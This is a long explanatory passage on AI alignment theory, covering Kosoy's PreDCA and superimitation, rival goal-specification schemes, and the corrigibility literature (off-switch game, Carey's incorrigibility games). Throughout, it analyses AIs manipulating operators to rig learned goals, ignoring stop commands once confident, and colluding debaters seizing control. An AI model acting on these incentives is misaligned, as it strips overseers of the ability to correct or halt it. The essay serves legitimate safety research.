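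The analogy answers the argument from variety, since a proof can cover infinitely many attacks without examining them one by one. But Kosoy is still looking for a proof like the ones cryptographers have, and the known results don't yet give her what she needs. Another of her examples of provable convergence, reinforcement learning in small, simple environments, assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that a realistic agent can't make that assumption, because no hypothesis it has the resources to compute could fully describe the world. Infra-Bayesianism is her attempt to do without the assumption. The same document notes that the priors for which efficient learning is possible are too limited to represent sophisticated models of the world, and usually don't favour simple hypotheses.

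## Whose wishes count, and as of when

Suppose the AI on the building site believes a true hypothesis and has correctly identified the operator. It still needs to know which point in time to take her wishes from. She may want a stone facade now and a glass one in June, after the AI has talked to her every day for months. An AI that serves whatever she wants at the time can make its work easier by changing what she wants.

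PreDCA avoids this by serving the operator as she was before the AI existed. Kosoy's superimitation keeps that rule but changes much of the rest of the proposal. Three schemes by other researchers also define an AI's goal through particular people, but they locate those people in quite different ways.

### Learning a goal without changing it

An AI that learns its values from people's answers has many ways to influence those answers without lying or breaking into anything. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that the AI could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired or unusually alert, or use leading questions and deliberately ambiguous language.

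*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it. According to the published version, the AI might push the learning in a convenient direction, refuse to learn, or "learn" facts it already knows. It might also choose an action that is worse than another according to every reward function it could end up with.

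An example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how that last result can happen. The AI thinks the operator is equally likely to want a concrete facade or a stone one. Concrete is easy, so the AI can score 10 if that is its goal, but only 4 if its goal is stone. If it builds the wrong one, it scores 0. A neutral question always gets a true answer. A leading question gets the answer "concrete" whenever the operator wants concrete, and four times out of five when she wants stone.

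| Rule for setting the goal | Neutral question | Leading question | Leading question that costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever she answers | 7 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| Whatever she wanted before the question | 7 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

Under the first rule, the AI prefers the leading question even when asking it lowers its score by one point whichever goal results. It then scores 9 instead of 10 if the goal becomes concrete, and 3 instead of 4 if the goal becomes stone. The AI still prefers the question because it makes concrete, the easier goal, more likely.

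Under the second rule, a leading question only weakens the evidence. After the answer "concrete", the chance that she really wants concrete is just 5 in 9. The AI now has a reason to ask the neutral question, and would give up as much as 1.6 points to be able to ask it.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the environment. If $R$ is a reward function, $\mu$ a possible environment and $h$ everything the AI has seen and done so far, then

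$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The factor $P(R \mid \mu)$ gives the goal that each environment implies, and the AI can't change it. The AI's actions affect only what it learns about which environment it is in.

A process is *unriggable* if the AI can't change the expected probability of any reward function by choosing a different policy. In the example, the leading question raises the expected probability of the concrete goal from 0.5 to 0.9 under the first rule, but leaves it at 0.5 under the second, because $0.9 \times 5/9 = 0.5$. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

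Neither property makes the goal correct. An AI that builds in stone whatever the evidence has an uninfluenceable goal too.

### The operator before the AI

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the causal loop between the AI and the user to find when the AI begins to influence her. The AI is then supposed to imitate only the user's past, so that it has no incentive to modify her.

The AI can still take into account what the operator does after Monday morning, because her program at 9:00 on Monday already determines how she would answer either a leading question or a neutral one on Friday. The AI's choice of question determines which answer she actually gives. It doesn't change her utility function, which depends on her whole policy, including the answers she would have given to questions the AI didn't ask.

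Drugging her wouldn't help the AI either. If the drug changes her program, the drugged woman is no longer the agent whose goals count. If the drug counts as an input, her response to it was already part of her policy on Monday.

In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the operator's program on Monday is a fact about the environment, and the formula for inferring a goal from a program gives $P(R \mid \mu)$. Their paper uses ordinary probabilities and a Cartesian agent, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to PreDCA, but the reasoning seems to carry over.

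The AI may still be able to influence the past if someone then was predicting it. If the operator had accurately worked out on Sunday what the AI would do, and this had changed what she wanted, her goals would depend on the AI's policy, just as the predictor's decision depends on the player in Newcomb's problem. This probably matters little for a human operator, but more for schemes that consult an idealised person with unlimited computing power.

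Targeting the operator's past goals is also less attractive if she changes for good reasons. The scheme can handle changes that come from learning. If reading about a fire makes her prefer stone to timber, her program on Monday already contained that response, so the AI can interpret the new preference as an old goal applied to new information. But some changes, such as the slow effects of age on the brain, don't arrive as inputs. After such a change, the AI would continue to pursue the goals she had when she was younger.

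The operator's later self would then have as much say as her earlier self wanted to give her. Most people would probably give their later selves quite a lot, but this can bring back the original problem. If the operator's goal on Monday was to get whatever she wants at any given time, the AI can satisfy it by changing what she wants later. She is protected only if she also wanted not to be manipulated and the AI inferred this correctly.

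Even with a fixed goal, the AI may have reason to influence the overseer. If it expects her to do something that would frustrate her own goals, it may want to talk her out of it. Whether it would obey her if she told it to stop is a separate question.

### Doing better than the person imitated

In superimitation, the AI receives the policy of another agent, which Kosoy calls the *original*, and pursues that agent's goals significantly better than the agent does. Research on inferring goals from behaviour usually aims only to match the original, or to improve on it by removing random errors.

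The AI finds the one user in each hypothesis and infers her utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user to evaluate outcomes under that hypothesis. Kosoy stresses that this specifies what the AI should optimise, and that a practical algorithm, whose details she doesn't yet know, would have to approximate it without going through every hypothesis.

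*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies a central difficulty with the idea. An agent's goal can presumably be inferred almost exactly only as its agency score approaches infinity. But an agent with an infinite score already behaves optimally, so the AI can't improve on it. A human's score is finite, so errors in the inferred goal might cancel out what the AI gains by pursuing it more effectively. The AI therefore needs some advantage over the human.

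One option is to give the AI more actions and observations than its human overseer has, with a rule that translates them into hers. But if her goal includes enjoying herself, the AI doesn't satisfy it by having the apparent experience of a person enjoying herself. The AI could instead act alongside her and observe everything she does. Kosoy objects that this amounts to an experience machine, which gives people pleasant experiences instead of real achievements, and that it is unclear how an AI could fully observe a person in practice.

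Both options also make the AI superhuman only by giving it better inputs and outputs. Kosoy prefers to give it better computing hardware, so that it can run computations faster than the original or run some that the original can't. This seems closer to what people mean by greater intelligence. If an operator would plan the crane's route perfectly given a year to think, her AI could then do that year's thinking in a minute.

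### Her beliefs as well as her wishes

Kosoy's definition of success refers to the user's beliefs too. If $U$ is the user's utility function and $\zeta$ her beliefs, an aligned AI approximately maximises

$$E_{\zeta}[U \mid \pi]$$

over its policies $\pi$. It may seem strange to use her beliefs when the AI's could be more accurate. Kosoy's answer is that a person deciding which AI to run has to judge the options by her own beliefs, and by those beliefs this AI is the best choice. The AI still benefits from seeing more evidence. If the operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the ground is clay, the AI starts from 70% and revises this after reading a soil survey that she hasn't seen.

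In this framing, alignment requires the AI to have both the right utility function $U$ and the right prior $\zeta$. An AI with the right utility function but a prior very different from the overseer's could still settle on a hypothesis that the overseer would never have accepted, such as a simulation hypothesis.

The AI's prior won't match the overseer's exactly, even if both favour simple hypotheses, because they may measure simplicity differently. Kosoy says this wouldn't matter if the AI could always learn from its mistakes. But the real world contains traps (irreversible mistakes), so the difference does matter, though perhaps not critically. If the difference is too large, the AI may have to rely more on the beliefs it infers from her behaviour.

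A weaker requirement is the *Hippocratic principle*, which Kosoy proposed in her running thread of short posts. It says that, in expectation according to the user's beliefs, the AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if she handled them on her own:

$$E_{\zeta}[U \mid \text{AI acts}] \;\geq\; E_{\zeta}[U \mid \text{user acts alone}].$$

She motivates the principle with a user who already has such an AI and could either run it or keep looking for a better design. The user could do that search without the AI, so if the principle holds, running the AI is at least as good by the user's own standards. An AI that fully met Kosoy's main criterion would also satisfy this principle, provided that leaving matters to the user was among its options.

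The principle only compares averages. Suppose the operator's own plan is worth 9, while the AI's plan has a 90% chance of being worth 12 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. The AI's plan has an expected value of 9.8, so the principle allows it, even though there is a 10% chance she will wish she had done the job herself. The principle doesn't let her veto particular actions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists it as a weak version of corrigibility that might be feasible, and is fairly pessimistic about stronger versions.

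### Bargaining between possible users

When PreDCA finds several benign precursors, it has to combine their goals. One way is to put their utility functions on a common scale and add them up, but a utility function has no natural unit. Multiplying the operator's utilities by 100 doesn't change her behaviour, so PreDCA can't infer from her behaviour how much weight her utilities should get relative to the manager's.

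Superimitation has only one user per hypothesis, but different hypotheses may have different users. Kosoy thinks that maximising expected utility, with each user counting only in her own hypothesis, is probably not the best way to combine their preferences. One reason is that it doesn't facilitate acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate because each expects the other to do the same. She therefore adds a second stage. The AI infers each possible user's beliefs $\zeta_i$ as well as her utility function $U_i$, and then performs *Nash bargaining*, a standard method from game theory. With $\pi_0$ as the policy from the first stage, it chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

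$$\prod_i \Big( E_{\zeta_i}[U_i \mid \pi] - E_{\zeta_i}[U_i \mid \pi_0] \Big)$$

among those that leave no possible user worse off than $\pi_0$ would.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the operator is the user and a colleague lives next door to the site. In the other, their roles are swapped. In both worlds, the user gets 10 from a tall building and 9 from a low one, while the neighbor gets 0 from a tall building and 5 from a low one.

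The first-stage policy serves only the user in each world, so it puts up a tall building in both, and each woman expects $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. With a low building in both worlds, each expects $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7$. Nash bargaining selects this second policy, under which both women gain 2. Each loses 1 in the world where she is the user and gains 5 in the world where she isn't.

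The Nash product also avoids the problem of units, because multiplying one person's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the best policy unchanged. However, an ordinary Nash product gives every bargainer equal weight, and Kosoy's outline doesn't mention any other weighting. A possible user from a very improbable hypothesis, including any simulator the AI had mistaken for the user, would then seem to bargain on the same terms as the real operator. The operator has some protection, since by her own beliefs no bargain can leave her worse off than $\pi_0$. But if the first stage gave simulators a large share of the influence, she will bargain from a poor starting point.

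### Treating the user as a Cartesian agent

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether humans reason as physicalists. If they don't, an AI that interprets the operator as a physicalist may misread her. Removing the monotonicity principle has made the physicalist interpretation easier to accept, but people struggle with the idea that they occupy no special place in the universe.

For this case Kosoy has the variant in which the AI treats only the user as a Cartesian agent. She calls such an AI *transcartesian*. Each of its hypotheses includes an additional function,

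$$\tau: \Phi \to (A_0 \times O_0)^{\leq \omega},$$

which takes a complete physical history of the universe and returns the sequence, finite or infinite, of the user's actions and observations within it. The hypothesis must be consistent with her source code, so her recorded actions have to be the ones her program would output.

The bridge rules $\tau$ add to the length of a hypothesis, so a transcartesian AI could come to believe a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would find implausible. Kosoy doesn't consider this an alignment problem, because the same hypothesis would also convince the user. This is consistent with her criterion, under which the AI should use the user's beliefs, but it means the AI would share the user's mistake instead of correcting it.

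If the goal depends only on what the operator does and observes, the AI may be able to satisfy her by showing her convincing pictures of a finished building. Fixing her goals as of an earlier time doesn't prevent this, because the AI would be tampering with her observations, not her goals. Kosoy says the framework can be extended to *hidden rewards*, which depend on states of the world that the operator may not observe directly. She also describes a hybrid in which the loss depends on both the operator's history and which programs are running. Some such extension seems necessary if the operator wants a real building.

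A third possibility is to interpret the user as Cartesian, keep the AI physicalist, and translate her utility function into physicalist form. Under the original framework, this translation would have lost any wish she had for a particular computation not to run. Kosoy thought the loss might be insignificant, since the AI would have no strong incentive to run such computations.

### When Kosoy would build it

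In 2023, Kosoy described superimitation as an informal model that draws on mathematical ideas. She plans to formalise it first with completely unrealistic assumptions, and then to replace these with more realistic ones. The last theoretical stage is a model that people could conceivably implement in a utopian scenario, for example if all research on AI capabilities stopped and they had a century to get the system started.

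Kosoy claims that superimitation has two advantages over competing approaches. It includes an account of how to prevent mesa-optimisers, and it doesn't greatly limit the AI's abilities, because the AI pursues goals in the world directly and doesn't need humans to understand its plans. She concedes that the safety measures may still have some drawbacks. In a favourable review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her husband, who discloses the relationship, values the protocol mainly as a proof of concept and expects better ideas to follow.

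More recently, a critic hoped that Kosoy and a collaborator would not decide unilaterally that they had specified alignment properly and then try to build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she does hope to build one based on superimitation or a later version of it, but only once the theory is much more developed. Researchers must first reduce its assumptions to a simple, intuitive core and test them against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They must also build scaled-down models and examine them with interpretability tools derived from the theory.

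Her last condition is that waiting for still stronger evidence is no longer feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to agree to a pause. She would support a global moratorium that also applied to her own group. Without one, she doesn't commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come.

These conditions concern whether the theory is correct. They don't cover who would sit at the terminal when the AI starts, even though the AI would from then on serve that person's goals as they were that day.

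### A person reconstructed from data

Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), written ten years before PreDCA, defined a goal through a person who doesn't have to be present. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values by what somebody would conclude under better conditions, instead of writing the values down. Christiano offered his version as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

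The definition has four steps:

1. Researchers record data about one person, such as detailed brain scans.
2. They define $H$ as the simplest model that explains the data. In principle, a brute-force search would find it.
3. They define $T$ as a hypothetical environment in which $H$ can use a computer with unlimited time and memory.
4. $H$ deliberates for as long as it likes, and the process eventually outputs a number. The AI tries to make this number as high as possible.

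An AI can influence the number because $H$ can use its computer to simulate worlds like ours, watch what the AI does in them, and output a high number if the AI behaves well. Christiano suggests that $H$ could control the AI's behaviour in detail this way, even encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. The AI only has to reason about what the process would probably output, without running it.

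Christiano had argued that an AI as intelligent as we are could work out whatever we can, for example that $H$ would disapprove of torture. In the discussion of his post *formalizing value extrapolation*, several readers doubted this. One commenter imagined replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but that nobody can reverse in practice. The definition would first recover the scans from the hash by brute force, and then continue as before. The goal would be the same, and we would still know that it treats torture as bad. But the AI couldn't conclude this from the definition, because it couldn't break the hash. So it isn't safe to assume that the AI can follow our reasoning about $H$.

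Christiano answered that the AI could use the models that people have of one another, or ask us. The commenter replied that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and that it wasn't clear what it would ask or how we could answer, since we can't formally define torture. Christiano himself later called this a basic concern. It seems to apply less to PreDCA, whose definition refers to someone the AI can see through a camera from the first day.

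Other objections concern what would happen to $H$. Someone who spends a century alone with a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill. Christiano expected $H$ to begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, perhaps including copies of itself. He conceded that its values could still change. $H$ would soon notice that it is in a hypothetical situation, and Christiano thought that in its place he would change his mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Another commenter worried that if people's real values are largely selfish, $H$ would tell the AI to benefit $H$ and its companions instead of anyone on Earth.

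The possible exception to PreDCA's protection against tampering applies here by design, because $H$ is supposed to predict the AI. The AI's policy could therefore influence which goal $H$ settles on, and the AI would prefer one that is easy to satisfy. One reader thought this might count against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that $H$ should take no input from the AI and shouldn't simulate it until $H$ has learned to do so safely. This would help, but it depends on $H$ holding back.

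The AI also starts work before it knows what $H$ would decide. Until it finds out, it has a reason to acquire computing power but no understanding of human values to limit how it does so. One commenter feared that it might consume the whole universe trying to find out. Another thought that an AI capable of taking over the world for $H$'s sake could also work out that $H$ would want it to do so without destruction.

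Finally, $H$ may not be a faithful copy. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says that the statistician George Box's warning that all models are wrong applies to Christiano's mathematical model of a brain. A model could fit every scan and still diverge from the real person over centuries of thought in an environment unlike any she has known. Christiano had warned in an earlier post, *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), that another agent with control over the environment could secretly determine what such a specification produces. He thought different measures of complexity might solve some of these problems individually, but not all of them in general.

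$H$ is fixed as of the recording date, so one reader asked what would happen once people had greatly modified themselves. Christiano replied that $H$ could simulate the kinds of minds they would become. The modified people would then depend on someone from their distant past to imagine them accurately.

### Values read from the brain

June Ku's MetaEthical AI starts from a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it, and assumes unlimited computing power. Her abstract for *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* describes how the AI would derive a goal from this model.

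The AI first finds the structure of a brain's thoughts by choosing a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes, compresses its behaviour well and gives a charitable interpretation of the person. It then works out what the thoughts are about. Sense data refer to their own occurrence, and more complex thoughts get their meaning from logical and causal combinations of simpler ones. The algorithm shows how the person decides what to do and which considerations she relies on when she decides what to value or how to make decisions. The AI works out the implications of those considerations to determine what the person should do.

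The AI would then have evidence of the operator's goals besides how she handles the crane. If she decides what to value partly by asking whether she could justify those values to the people on the ground, the AI would apply that test more consistently than she does.

Ku's method can use what happens inside the brain as well as behaviour, which may help to distinguish a mistake from a preference. Its requirement of charity is also the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable. Charity still needs an exact definition, because how to interpret the operator's lapses on Friday afternoons charitably depends on what counts as reasonable.

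In the discussion of the talk, one questioner preferred Christiano's scheme because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. Christiano leaves the philosophy to $H$, whereas Ku builds into the AI an account of what it means for someone to be right about what they should do. If that account is wrong, the AI will apply the wrong standard to everyone.

The same questioner doubted that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views, and suggested that their surroundings, especially competition for status, may have a large influence. If such competition makes many people want to protect their present views from further reflection, an AI that faithfully extracts their norms might extract that wish too. This is a problem for any scheme with a fixed target, including PreDCA, whose target might be fixed while the operator is caught up in a moral panic.

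### One question and answer, replayed

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI (*question-answer counterfactual interval*), picks out a stretch of time instead of a brain. A person receives a file containing a question, works on it for a limited period with ordinary tools, and saves a file containing an answer. Both files are long enough to be very unlikely to appear anywhere by chance, so they can mark the interval.

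The AI's goal refers to these markers. Within each hypothesis about the world, the definition locates the question file, replaces its contents with a different question, lets the hypothetical world run forward, and reads what appears in place of the answer. This produces a function that returns the person's answer to any question one could put in the file. Her answer may call the function with further questions, so she can pass her notes to another run of the same interval. Repeated runs of a few days in one room can then form a very long chain of deliberation, whose final output determines how the AI should judge its actions.

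QACI needs no measure of agency and doesn't infer goals from behaviour. If the operator lets a load swing over people, QACI concludes nothing from this about what she wants, because it uses only what she writes. This removes one source of error but makes the result depend on the quality of her answers. Repeating the interval doesn't make her wiser, and a mistake in one set of notes carries over into the next.

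Locating the files precisely is also difficult, because a computer may hold copies of the question in its memory, on its disk and in a backup, and someone has to define which of them the hypothetical change should affect. If the screen shows the new question while a backup still contains the old one, she may notice the difference. Even without such a mismatch, she may realise that she is in a hypothetical interval because the question is strange. As with $H$, realising this could change how she answers.

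Leake's person is a real human in a familiar room, and the definition changes only what she reads. This also gives her an advantage over Christiano's $H$, who has to remain sane and well-meaning in a world with no limits.

### What the living person can still affect

The table compares the five schemes as defined. The last column covers only the living person's influence on the AI's goal, not whether she could stop the AI.

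| Scheme | What the AI locates | Evidence it uses | When the target is fixed | What say the living person retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreDCA | The programs of agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, narrowed to the user or users | Causal relationships and behaviour | Before the AI exists | Her words and actions are evidence about her earlier goals; her later wishes count as far as those goals favour them |
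| Superimitation | The program of the one agent in a tight causal loop with the AI | The loop, her behaviour and possibly some of her thoughts | When the AI begins to influence her | The same, with her earlier beliefs also counting |
| Indirect normativity | A model of one person, placed in a hypothetical environment | Recorded data, such as brain scans | When researchers record the data | None directly; the AI may observe or ask her to help it predict the model |
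| MetaEthical AI | Decision algorithms in human brains | A causal model of the world and the brains in it | At the time the causal model describes the brains | Her norms count as the AI interprets and extends them, even where she disagrees with the result |
| QACI | A question file, an answer file and the interval between them | The contents of the two files | During the interval | None after the interval, unless her answers hand some control to her later self |

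## Whether the identified overseer can still correct the system

PreDCA treats everything the operator does once the AI is running, including pressing the red button, as evidence about the goals she had before the AI existed. When Kosoy first proposed the protocol, she listed this inherent "incorrigibility" among her main concerns. Once the AI is confident enough that it has found and classified its precursors correctly, it will defer to them only as far as the goals it has inferred require.

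How far the overseer can correct the system depends on what the AI could still learn from her. If the AI isn't sure whether she would approve of a plan, it has a reason to let her stop the plan, but that reason weakens as the AI becomes more certain.

### What a press tells an uncertain AI

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse this with a small model. On the building site, the AI might have a plan for moving a heavy load. It can carry out the plan at once without consulting the operator, tell her the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off. The plan is worth $U$ to her, and switching off is worth 0. The AI wants to maximise value for her, but only she knows $U$.

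A rational operator stops the plan exactly when $U$ is negative. Compared with the better of the AI's other two options, waiting then gains

$$\Delta = \min\big\{E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}.$$

If the plan looks good on average, the second term is smaller, and it measures the harm the operator would prevent. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

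This depends on the button being pressed by someone who knows what she wants. If presses were random, an AI that waited would go ahead or stop by chance, and it could do at least as well by choosing the option it expected to be better. So this AI, unlike one that treats the press as a bare observation, has a reason to take into account who pressed the button.

The table applies the formula to an AI whose estimate of $U$ is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The last column also assumes that the operator gives the wrong answer 1% of the time.

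| Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance that the plan is harmful | Gain from waiting, no errors | Gain from waiting, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | −0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | −0.010 |

The basic game assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the payoff, but on a real site the crane stands idle while the operator reads. If that delay reduces the payoff by even 0.001, the loss from asking is over 500 times the expected gain for the AI in the last row, so it will go ahead without asking her.

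Human errors have a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the AI is certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They don't always regard this as a defect. For example, they say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the passenger a big red off switch. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an AI that is too sure of what the human wants, and knows she is irrational, has less incentive to let her switch it off, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it is hardly useful.

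Even if the AI knew the operator's goals exactly, her commands could still be useful, because she might have noticed a frayed cable that the AI had missed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and it applies to PreDCA too. But her commands stay useful in this way only while she can see or understand things that the AI can't.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but an AI that works beside the operator for months keeps learning. The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the resulting problem *fully updated deference*. An AI that accepts correction because correction is informative will look for the same information wherever it is easiest to get. Once it has learned everything worth the effort of learning, it will act on its best estimate, and a person who then tells it to stop gives it no new reason to do so.

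Some uncertainty about a person's goal may never go away. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an assistant can infer from a person's choice when every action that is best under her true goal is also best under some other goal. For example, one goal might require the operator to slow the crane, while slowing it or keeping it steady might serve another equally well. If the AI starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely and sees her slow the crane, it should be only two-thirds confident of the first goal, however rational it thinks she is.

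An AI with some permanent uncertainty about the overseer's goal has a reason to defer to her only if her command would help to resolve that uncertainty. Suppose the AI has learned all it can and still gives a 60% chance to her preferring stone and 40% to concrete. A building that mixes the two is worth 8 under the first goal and 5 under the second, and stopping work is worth nothing. The AI also predicts that a loud noise at noon will make her press the stop button whichever goal she has, so its probabilities stay the same when she presses it. Continuing to build is still worth $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 5 = 6.8$, so the AI doesn't stop.

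In its ideal form, PreDCA starts with an AI that has little left to learn from the operator. Once the AI has found her program, it can in principle compute how she would react to any plan, including whether she would press the button, without showing her the plan. A real AI would have to estimate her program from camera footage and conversation, so it would have much to learn from her at first. She would therefore have the most influence over it early on, when it is also least able to do damage, and less as it comes to understand her.

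### Errors the AI doesn't know it could make

The off-switch theorem assumes that the AI's uncertainty is well founded. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when it isn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory of humans and AIs working towards a goal that only the human knows.)

In Carey's main example, the human's goal depends on a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to her, so she gains 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and loses 50 if it is 1. A safe action is worth 1. She knows $\theta$ and can recommend either action. The AI has the right formula in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth a programmer has made a sign error and the AI calculates $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than the safe action's value of 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky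 action whatever she recommends.

As a result, she loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers her average by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so her average is negative however she plays. Giving the AI a shutdown action doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects no benefit from using it. The AI is uncertain about $\theta$ and willing to learn it from her, but neither value of $\theta$ would change its decision.

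Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI ignores her. Her average rises to 0.9.
- If the AI can take a route on which the button doesn't work, the faulty version takes it and the average is negative again.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when its formula is right, so it does no useful work.
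- Paying the AI what it would have expected to earn without a shutdown works if avoiding the button costs it something. It fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the button's hardware.

Carey made up the probabilities and payoffs, so they can't show how common such failures would be. But one consequential error that the AI doesn't consider possible is enough to make the argument work. An error in its prior could have the same effect. Carey thinks people want a shutdown button for exactly the situation in which the other safeguards have failed, so the button should depend on much weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. The alternative is to make the AI uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far more computation than is feasible.

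Such an error could enter PreDCA in many places. Its designers have to choose how to measure simplicity, which random policies to compare a person with, and how close an agent must be to count as the user. The AI is uncertain about the operator, but not about these choices. Earlier, the agency score led it to conclude that she doesn't mind loads passing over people on Friday afternoons. If she stops the crane on several later Fridays, that might correct this belief, but it wouldn't correct the scoring rule behind it.

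### Stop commands and a goal from the past

PreDCA's target is fixed in the past, so the AI has to work out what a stop command reveals about the operator as they were then. The cases below follow from the definitions, but Kosoy does not give them.

The AI is 95% sure that the operator, as she was on the first Monday, would have wanted a glass tower. Finishing it is worth 10 if that is right and −20 if it is wrong, and stopping is worth 0. In the first week, the operator, who has changed her mind, presses the button. The AI thinks there was a 90% chance of this if the tower conflicts with her Monday goals and a 1% chance otherwise, so it is now 83% sure that the tower conflicts with them. Continuing has an expected value of about −14.8, so the AI stops.

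Now suppose she gives the same order in the same way, but first presses the button a year later. The AI knows that people change, so it has another explanation for the press, which is that her goals may have changed since that Monday. It thinks there was a 30% chance that she would press the button even if the tower was exactly what she wanted then. After the press, it thinks there is only a 14% chance that the tower conflicts with her Monday goals. Continuing is worth about 5.9, so the AI keeps building.

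The AI should take the overseer's objection seriously if new information prompted it, but not if her values have simply drifted, unless her earlier self wanted her later wishes to prevail.

Suppose an intruder forces the overseer to order the AI to lower a load of copper onto his truck. A machine that obeys every order from the terminal would do it, but an AI that acts for her goals can refuse, which is an advantage of PreDCA. The same reasoning applies, however, when the pressure is legitimate. If a safety inspector threatens to fine her unless she halts the work, and she reluctantly presses the stop button, that is weak evidence that she wants the work to stop. The AI would comply only if stopping serves her goals, which may include avoiding fines and obeying the law.

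**The AI has found the wrong person.** If the intruder started the AI and it took him for its user, it treats the operator as somebody interfering with his plans. Her command matters only if it affects how well his goals will turn out, or if the AI still suspects that she is the user. Under the one-user rule, the AI may be unable to suspect this, since no evidence can restore a hypothesis that it discards for containing too many users. A stop button would be most useful in this situation, but the operator can't stop the AI by convincing it that she wants it to stop.

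### How Kosoy answers

Kosoy's first answer is that *corrigibility* is so underspecified that she isn't sure it is solved, "rather than dissolved", even in "the Book", the mathematician Paul Erdős's imaginary book containing the perfect proof of every theorem. In other words, a full understanding of agents might show that there was never a single property to achieve. That may be true of the general concept, which covers everything from obeying a button to not manipulating people. The answer is less convincing for the narrower question of whether the AI stops when its real operator tells it to, because Carey's games show that this question can be stated exactly and has a definite answer.

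She also thinks that sufficiently powerful interpretability tools, which let people examine an AI's internals, could reduce the problem. Such tools might be particularly useful here because PreDCA gives the AI an explicit user and utility function. Before letting the AI act, the designers could check whether the user is the operator and whether the utility function places any value on the people under the crane. But they would have to check while they could still change the AI. If they discovered the mistake a month later, they would need some other way to stop the AI.

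The operator's own goals may also include being able to stop the AI. If she values having her orders obeyed, an AI acting for her should keep the button working. How much this protects her depends on how much weight the AI gives that wish. Suppose the AI is certain that she has raised a false alarm and that stopping would set back her other goals by 10 units. It stops if having her order obeyed is worth 12 units to her, but continues if it is worth only 3. The AI has to infer this value from her behaviour, so an error in the inference could remove the protection just when she needs it to correct that error. She also gets no protection if the AI has mistaken someone else for its user.

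Kosoy also suggested combining PreDCA with the Hippocratic principle to avoid catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. This could make the AI more cautious, but the user would still have no veto.

### Why other forms of control fare badly in this framework

In a separate comment about incorrigibility in infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy argues that trying to control a physicalist AI without giving it the operator's goals would be worse than giving it those goals. She presents the framework as one case of a more general idea, that agents become less corrigible as they become qualitatively more capable. She gives examples of familiar safety measures that become much more dangerous when the AI is a physicalist.

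A physicalist agent has no ordinary concept of the near future, since a program that runs in a thousand years counts as much to it as one that runs today. Designers therefore can't simply make it care mainly about the near future so that it has no reason to make dangerous long-term plans. The closest equivalent is to make it care mainly about its own source code running with short inputs, as it would early in its life. But the agent can then take over the world and run its code with whatever short inputs it likes.

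*Debate* is a proposal in which two AIs argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. It needs one side's loss to be the other's gain, which the monotonicity principle rules out. If $L$ is one debater's loss, running more programs can't increase $L$ or the opponent's loss $-L$, so $L$ must be constant. Kosoy concludes that the debaters would cooperate to take over the world, and then run each of their programs with the input "I won the debate".

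An AI meant only to make forecasts has a similar incentive. It could take over and run itself on inputs that show all its forecasts coming true.

Kosoy later removed the monotonicity principle, so the argument about debate no longer works as stated. The other two arguments don't seem to depend on that principle, and they explain why she doesn't just give the AI a narrower job. Physicalism is her defence against simulators who attack the AI through its beliefs, and she thinks it makes most protocols that don't learn human values less safe. If these attacks are a serious danger, such protocols might be "doomed" with or without physicalism.

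### Soto's worry about lock-in

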